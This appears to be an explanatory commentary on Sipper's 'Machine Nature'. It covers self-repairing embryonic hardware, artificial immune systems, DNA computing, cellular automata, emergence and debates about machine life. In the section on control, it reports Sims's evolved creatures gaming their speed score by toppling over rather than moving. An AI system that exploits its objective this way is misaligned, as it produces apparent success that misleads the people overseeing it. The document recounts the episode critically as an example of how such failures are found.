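The Lausanne group's answer to chapter 7's question of how a computer could heal was "embryonics", short for embryonic electronics. Every cell stores the whole genome and runs the gene for its position, as in the group's "biodule" boxes. Mange, Sipper and colleagues (2000) explain in *Toward Robust Integrated Circuits* that a cell works out its position by reading the coordinate of the neighbour on its left and adding one.

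The group's demonstration was the BioWatch, which counts minutes and seconds with four cells, one for each digit. Suppose the row has a fifth, spare cell and the third cell fails. The failed cell lets signals pass straight through, so the fourth cell reads the coordinate 2 from the second cell, adds one, and becomes number 3. The spare becomes number 4.

| Physical cell | Coordinate and task before the fault | Coordinate and task after the fault |
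|---|---|---|
| A | 1: tens of minutes | 1: tens of minutes |
| B | 2: minutes | 2: minutes |
| C | 3: tens of seconds | bypassed |
| D | 4: seconds | 3: tens of seconds |
| E | spare | 4: seconds |

Every cell already holds all the instructions, so no cell has to fetch them and no central controller has to reassign the tasks. But the watch has only one spare, so it survives only one fault. It also loses the correct time, because cell D was counting seconds and has no record of the tens. Sipper and his colleagues acknowledged that a practical watch would need more cells to preserve the time during a repair.

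In this design, every cell also needs enough memory to store the complete genome. One faulty cell shuts down its entire column, so in a grid of 20 rows a single fault wastes 19 healthy cells. Mange and colleagues therefore divided each cell into smaller units called molecules, including some spares. Each molecule contains two copies of its main component and compares their outputs. If they differ, the molecule is faulty and a neighbour replaces it. The column shuts down only if the cell cannot repair itself.

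Large chips now commonly include spare parts, though without the artificial genomes. Willison, in *100x Defect Tolerance*, notes that designers have used spare cores (processing units) for decades. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, needs 132 working cores but is built with 144, so up to 12 can be defective. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* describes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 1% to 1.5% of its cores in reserve, and traces the approach to makers of memory chips. These spares mainly deal with manufacturing defects, while embryonic chips were also meant to cope with faults that appear years later, for example in an aircraft or spacecraft.

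Research on that harder problem continues. *A Self-Healing Hardware Architecture for Safety-Critical Digital Embedded Devices* (2019) cites the Lausanne work and mentions a related biologically inspired design for nuclear power plant control systems. The original project is over. *The Embryonics Project*, a page on Sipper's website, describes it in the past tense and lists its best demonstration as a BioWatch that ran on a wall of several thousand FPGAs.

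The word "healing" is also doubtful here. According to Electronic Design's *Electronic Sensing and Current Drive Self-Healing "Skin"* (2025), nearly all self-healing electronics work around a defect without repairing it. The BioWatch does the same. Some new materials do close their own cuts. But Nanowerk (2026) reports that self-healing electronics have mostly been single conductors, and that a transistor is much harder to heal because a cut disturbs several precisely ordered layers at once.

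### An immune system for computers

In chapter 8 Sipper proposes immune systems as a defence against computer viruses. He and his colleagues had explained in their technical work that immune systems are attractive because they learn to recognise invaders and keep working when their surroundings change. The best-known way to imitate an immune system is negative selection, which Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) introduced in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*. They modelled it on the thymus, an organ where the body destroys immune cells that react to its own proteins, so that the surviving cells should react only to something foreign.

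The computer version makes random detectors, discards those that match normal activity, and treats any later match as a possible intrusion. Suppose that each piece of activity is a string of four bits, and that normal activity consists of 1010, 1011 and 0011. A detector matches a string if they agree on three adjacent bits in the same positions. The computer generates five random candidates:

| Candidate | Match with normal activity | Result |
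|---|---|---|
| 0110 | none | kept |
| 1011 | identical to 1011 | discarded |
| 0100 | none | kept |
| 0010 | starts like 0011 and ends like 1010 | discarded |
| 1101 | none | kept |

If the string 1110 then appears, the detector 0110 matches its last three bits and raises an alarm. The computer doesn't need a description of the attack beforehand. Each computer can also have its own random detectors, so one may catch an attack that another misses.

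The same example shows two weaknesses. The three detectors miss the abnormal string 0001, though adding the detector 0000 would fix that. A more serious weakness is that no permissible detector can catch the abnormal string 0010. A detector that caught it would have to share either the first three bits of 0010, and so match the normal string 0011, or the last three, and so match the normal string 1010.

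Random generation is wasteful too. Suppose a candidate has a 1% chance of matching any one normal pattern, and there are 1,000 unrelated patterns. The chance that it matches none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the computer has to generate about 23,000 candidates for each detector it keeps. Installing new software also changes normal activity, so the detectors may raise false alarms until the computer replaces them.

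In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (2005), Stibor, Mohr and colleagues questioned the method's main advantage. They found that one version needed examples of both normal and abnormal activity to classify accurately, while a standard statistical method needed only normal examples. Security software now commonly applies the chapter's general idea of looking for departures from normal behaviour, but it relies mainly on statistics and machine learning. Negative selection has remained a research topic.

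### Computing with DNA

Chapter 9 is about DNA computing, which began with an experiment by the American computer scientist Leonard Adleman. In *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems* (1994), he used DNA to work out whether a set of one-way flights between seven cities allowed a route that started in one particular city, ended in another, and visited every city exactly once. Computer scientists know of no fast method for large versions of this problem.

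Adleman relied on the fact that DNA letters pair up, A with T and C with G, so that two complementary strands stick together. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 letters. The sequence for a flight consisted of the last half of the departure city and the first half of the arrival city. With eight letters instead of 20, and ignoring the direction of the strands, it works like this:

- City P is GGACTTCA and city Q is CATGAGGT.
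- The flight from P to Q is TTCACATG.
- Any flight leaving Q starts with AGGT.
- The complement of Q is GTACTCCA. Its first half sticks to the end of the flight into Q, and its second half to the start of a flight out of Q.

The complement of a city therefore acts as a splint that holds two connecting flights end to end, and an enzyme joins them permanently. Adleman mixed many copies of all the flights and splints, and within seconds the molecules assembled themselves into an enormous number of random routes. To find the right one, he first copied only the routes with the correct start and end, until they far outnumbered the rest. He then sorted the strands by length and kept those with 140 letters, the length of seven 20-letter cities. Finally, for each city in turn, he kept only the strands that contained it, pulling them out with magnetic beads that carried the city's complement. Any strand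 that passed every test had seven stops and included all seven cities, so its route visited each city exactly once.

The laboratory work took about a week, for a puzzle that a person can solve in minutes. People were excited because the molecules tried so many routes at the same time. But the number of possible routes grows so quickly as cities are added that a test tube soon can't hold enough DNA. If flights connect every pair of cities, 22 cities allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ routes between a fixed start and end, and a set of strands with one for each route would weigh roughly 0.6 grams. With 32 cities, the set would weigh about 93 million tonnes.

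DNA computing is still confined to research, and researchers have mostly stopped trying to outperform electronic computers on conventional computing problems. Instead, they build molecular circuits that can respond directly to chemical inputs. In *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, Cherry and Qian (2025) trained a mixture of DNA molecules to classify patterns of 100 bits. They supplied examples together with the right answers, and the mixture stored the results of this training as molecular concentrations, which it used to classify new patterns. The mixture is far slower than a laptop, but it can operate inside a drop of liquid, where a laptop cannot.

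### Computing with cells

The cellular computers of chapter 10 are modelled on the cells of a body, with many simple units working together without a central processor. The standard mathematical version is the cellular automaton. In the simplest kind, cells in a row are either 0 or 1, and each sets its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Under one such rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The row 0001000 then changes to 0010100, and next to 0100010.

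It is hard to find a rule of this kind that makes the whole row do something useful. If all cells share one rule, there are only 256 possibilities and a computer can try them all. In the Lausanne group's "firefly" board, each of the 56 cells had its own rule. Specifying all the rules took 448 bits, which allows about 10¹³⁵ combinations, so the group used evolution to search for a good one. The board ran 1,000 times faster than a simulation on a powerful workstation because all its cells worked at once. Its builders acknowledged that getting the cells to blink together was a benchmark with no practical use.

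Researchers have since turned from evolution to learning here as well. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues replaced the list of bits with a small neural network, the same one in every cell, and trained it so that a single cell would grow into a picture of a lizard. When they also trained it on damaged pictures, the lizard could regrow missing parts. The cells rebuild the pattern from whatever is left of it, which is closer to how living tissue heals than the BioWatch's repair was, although the pattern is only an image on a screen.

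Neural cellular automata are an active research topic but not a common way to compute. Modern AI processors also have many units working in parallel, but the units share memory and run programs that software distributes centrally. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues trained cells whose rules consist of logic gates, and the cells learned the rules of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, from examples. An FPGA could in principle run such rules directly, with one small circuit per cell.

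## Control of evolved machines, machine life, and how critics responded

In chapters 11 to 14, Sipper asks how natural things differ from human-made ones, who controls evolution inside a computer, what a "scigineer" is, and whether human creations could take on a life of their own. He doesn't answer these questions in the prologue, but he wrote about most of them in technical papers, several with Edmund Ronald of the École Polytechnique in France. The papers show what he thought at the time, but he may not have put the same views in the book.

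### Natural and human-made things

Ordinary engineering starts from what someone wants. In their 2000 conference paper *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper describe it as translation between two languages. For example, a motel chain asks for a certain number of rooms on a certain plot. The engineer turns this into plans for prefabricated units, corridors and ducts, then works back from the plans to check the cost. Reliable theories let her predict how the building will behave before anyone builds it.

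Organisms are not designed, and a committee of the US National Research Council described some of the consequences in *Biological Inspiration for Computing*, a chapter of its 2005 report *Catalyzing Inquiry*. An organism has to feed, move, reproduce and defend itself with the same body, so it is good enough at each task but not the best possible at any. It also has leftover features from its ancestors. An engineer who wants to borrow one ability has to separate the parts responsible for it from the rest, often without a full biological explanation. Although birds showed that flight was possible, the committee points out that studying them did not lead to the aeroplane.

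Evolved machines fall somewhere in between. People evolve them for a purpose but don't draw up the plans, and the result can be as tangled as Thompson's circuit.

### Who is in charge

In his introduction to artificial life, Sipper wrote that once the programmer has defined fitness, evolution runs "without human intervention". On this account, the programmer chooses the goal but not how the computer reaches it.

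In practice the goal is harder to control than this suggests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Karl Sims, in work published in 1994, tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move over land. The creatures were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling the joints, and both the bodies and the networks evolved. Sims scored each creature on its average ground speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving a little longer.

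A rough calculation shows why height raised the score. When a rigid tower topples about its foot, its centre moves horizontally by half the tower's height. The centre of a 2-metre tower moves 1 metre, which averages 0.1 metres per second over ten seconds. A 20-metre tower scores ten times as much. Any increase in height therefore improved the score, whereas a partly formed leg might not have.

Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that the initial fall no longer counted. He had been in control throughout, in that he had written the scoring rule and could change it or stop the program. But the rule rewarded speed, and he had wanted active movement. The scores alone would have looked like success, so someone had to watch the creatures to find the mistake. It did no damage, because the falling towers were simulated.

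Lehman, Clune and their co-authors, who collected this story, think the most common reason digital evolution surprises researchers is probably that they selected for something other than what they meant to. They asked colleagues for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often evolution does what its designer intended.

A designer can also give up the fitness function. Thomas Ray did this in Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for processor time and memory. He wrote one program that could copy itself, the "Ancestor", and left the rest to evolution. Parasites soon appeared, small programs that reproduced by using the copying code of larger ones, and then parasites of the parasites. Ray had not planned any of these, but he had built the simulation and could switch it off. According to Sipper, Ray hoped that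 useful programs might eventually evolve in such a world and that people could extract them. Without a fitness function, however, Tierra favours programs that are good at surviving there, whether or not they are useful to people.

### Machines that surprise their designers

Sipper and his colleagues also wanted a way to tell when designers could not fully account for their own machines. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions:

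- **Design:** someone builds the system by specifying how its parts interact locally.
- **Observation:** an observer who knows the design describes what the whole system does, using different terms.
- **Surprise:** the observer cannot easily see how the local interactions produce the overall behaviour, and the surprise lasts.

In Craig Reynolds's simulation, for example, each bird follows three rules: avoid hitting its neighbours, match their velocity and stay close to them. None of the rules refers to a flock, yet the birds form one, which splits to pass an obstacle and rejoins behind it. Whether this passes the test depends on the observer, since someone who has thought about the rules for a while may no longer be surprised. Ronald and Sipper accepted that emergence could fade as engineers gained experience with a technique, so the label describes people's understanding as much as the machine.

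Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply the idea to two imaginary robots. One is a cart that delivers office mail by following lines on the floor. Its engineer understands the geometry and should meet no surprises. The other clears litter from offices at night. Its engineer evolves it, and in tests it removes 72% of the litter it finds. She cannot fully explain how it does this, and if the customer wants it to work somewhere else, she can only evolve it again there. She did expect it to work, though, so Ronald and Sipper call this an "unsurprising surprise".

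A "surprising surprise" catches the engineer completely off guard, and in engineering it is nearly always unpleasant. In the conference paper's invented example, an engineer trains a neural network to recognise known troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day in use. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, but cannot trace the failure to particular connections in the network and can only retrain it on the spot. Ronald and Sipper also cite a real embarrassment, the handwriting recogniser in Apple's Newton handheld computer, which the comic strip *Doonesbury* mocked.

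They distinguish trouble for the engineer from trouble for the customer. An evolutionary algorithm that works out how to pack goods may take an unpredictable time to run, but anyone can check the packing it finds. A program that distributes work among web servers may run well for months and then fail under the heaviest load. They recommend extremely rigorous testing for the riskier products. They would also have the company review the tests before launching any product that contains an emergent technique, which they think might save lives in some applications.

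This is good advice, but the face scanner had already passed its tests, and more of them under the same lamps would only have confirmed the 98.5%. The engineer needed to test it under different lighting, much as Thompson wanted to test his circuits at different temperatures. But she would have had to think of the lighting beforehand, and Sipper wanted adaptive machines because people cannot foresee everything. Ronald and Sipper also assume that conventionally engineered products need little testing. The crashing computers in Sipper's prologue are a counterexample, since people had written their programs line by line.

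Ronald and Sipper opened the conference paper with a picture of a bridge that Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack had designed by evolution. The bridge was structurally stable but had no recognisable pillars, arches or cables, and they expected that nobody would want to cross it. They attributed this partly to unfamiliarity, but also thought the public had a sound reason to trust designs that rest on a well-understood theory.

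They think engineers accept surprises because people now want machines for jobs that nobody can specify exactly. For example, no one can write down what makes a face recognisable, although everyone can tell when a machine recognises one correctly. Anyone who builds such a machine has to be a "scigineer", both the designer and the observer in the emergence test's terms.

### Whether a machine could be alive

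Some researchers in artificial life want to understand natural organisms or explore loosely defined problems, while others hope to create new forms of life. Ronald and Sipper wrote in 2000 that nobody had yet created any. So two years before *Machine Nature* appeared, Sipper did not think living machines existed, though the book's advertising later suggested machines were crossing the line into life.

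Sipper took the possibility of machine life seriously. In his introduction to artificial life, he argued that although the components of artificial-life systems are artificial, the higher-level phenomena are "completely genuine". He considered the reproduction of von Neumann's machine as real as reproduction in nature, and the flocking of Reynolds's birds as real as that of starlings. Researchers in the field therefore believe that life need not be carbon-based.

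The argument works better for some abilities than for others. A program that copies itself really makes a copy, just as a program that adds two numbers really adds them, but a program that simulates a stomach does not digest any food. Whether a program could be alive depends on whether life is more like copying or more like digestion, and examples of copying and flocking cannot show which.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, went further in *Digital Biology*, his 2001 book for general readers. Mattiussi's 2002 review, also titled *Digital Biology*, quotes him as writing that digital entities are "every bit as biological as you". In his view, a computer can contain a universe with its own rules, and whatever evolves there is real in that universe, not a simulation. He also thought that one general law explained brains, insect colonies and immune systems, both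 natural and digital. According to this law, complexity arises when many things interact with feedback and are disturbed from time to time.

The science writer Carl Zimmer disagreed in his review for The New York Times (2002). Computers, he wrote, replicate only "what we think we know about nature". Biologists admit that their models of the brain or the immune system are crude, and programs based on those models are cruder still. The most complex digital brains had a few thousand simulated neurons, while a human brain has 100 billion. He also mentioned that programmers had based a method of destroying computer viruses on a 1970s model of the immune system. Immunologists had since abandoned the model, but the software still worked. If a mistaken theory of life can produce good software, the software's success is not evidence that it captures what makes organisms alive.

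Neural networks have since become far larger, which weakens Zimmer's point about size but not his point about crude models. His argument is strong against anyone who thinks a program is alive because it copies an organism, but weaker against Bentley, who said he was doing something else. Bentley then needs another test for life, though, and his law does not supply one. The weather is complex and also consists of many things that interact with feedback, but few people would call it alive.

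The roboticist Rodney Brooks started from a practical disappointment. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, observed that neither artificial intelligence nor artificial life had produced anything that could pass for a living organism for more than an instant. He considered four explanations:

- Researchers had a few settings wrong, such as using three layers of artificial neurons where five would do. Brooks doubted this, because someone would probably have stumbled on the right settings by then.
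- Their models were too simple. He thought it unlikely that this was true of so many different aspects of biology.
- Their computers were too slow. Here he had a precedent. The chess program Deep Blue was essentially the same as its weaker predecessors, but its extra speed gave the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the impression that it had a plan.
- Their models lacked something fundamental that nobody had imagined.

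Brooks illustrated how such a gap could escape notice by describing a simulation of falling objects whose programmers had left out mass. The objects would seem to fall correctly, and the error would appear only when they collided. He suggested that the missing ingredient of life might be an unknown physical property, which would upset biology as X-rays and relativity had upset physics, or it might only be a new mathematical idea. As an example of the second possibility, he imagined scientists who had never heard of computation finding a working computer. Nothing in it would contradict their physics, but they would probably have to reinvent computation before they could explain what the computer was doing.

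Brooks was too pessimistic about scale, at least in computer vision. He suggested that recognising objects and facial expressions might require a new organising principle. Computers now do both using neural networks with many more layers, trained on much more data with much more computing power. We can't conclude from this that scale would also produce life, because many living things can't recognise faces.

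Mattiussi raised a similar worry with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. During the war, islanders in the South Seas saw aeroplanes bring goods. Afterwards they built imitation runways and a hut for a controller with wooden headphones, and waited for the planes to return. Mattiussi warned that a computer model can likewise reproduce the form of a natural process but miss something essential, even if it partly succeeds. Researchers trying to create life have no agreed sign of success, whereas the islanders could see that no planes had landed.

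### How readers and critics responded

There is little evidence of how people received *Machine Nature*. Its nine ratings on Goodreads range from two to five stars and average 4.1, but nine self-selected readers are too few to show much. In the only written comment, posted in July 2020, Dallas Hockley calls the book a "solid survey" that connects its subjects only to a degree and has many references for readers who want more. He thought it was still holding up decently for novices 18 years after publication. Ben-Gurion University's records also list a press item in New Scientist, *Machine Nature by Moshe Sipper*, dated 27 September 2002.

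Reviews of Bentley's *Digital Biology*, a similar book, give some idea of what critics wanted from the genre. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (2002) found it entertaining and well reasoned but repetitive once the reader has accepted its premise, and liked Bentley's account of evolving a coffee table from random blobs and then having someone build it. Zimmer valued the view from inside the field but complained that Bentley supported his promise of changed lives only with lists of future appliances, such as washing machines with spin cycles based on chaos theory. Mattiussi thought the book "essentially correct" and very readable, but worried that Bentley's skill at explaining the work made it look easier than it was.

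In *We have a lot to learn from ants* (Times Higher Education, 2002), the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby did not accept that Bentley's digital biology was real biology, but he expected its methods to change people's lives, probably more dramatically than robots would. His main complaint was that readers would be inspired but have no idea how to try any of it themselves.

Thimbleby made a related complaint about Nancy Forbes's *Imitation of Life* (2004), which covers many of the same techniques as *Machine Nature*. In Times Higher Education's *Nature lessons for computers* (2005), he judged it too technical for a popular book and not detailed enough about how the techniques work for private study. For example, Forbes reports that a computer scientist in Georgia has an efficient method for a problem, but does not explain it. He recommended the book for first-year university seminars, where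 students could look up the details together.

In *Biological Inspiration for Computing*, the National Research Council's committee assessed the field rather than popular accounts of it. The committee found "only a few examples" of successful innovations, even though it was willing to count ideas that had first arisen outside biology if they also applied to living systems. It concluded that biology's ultimate value for computing was still uncertain. It expected biology to help mainly with particular problems that computer scientists understood poorly or could not handle with existing technology, and it thought the possible benefits were large enough to justify more research.
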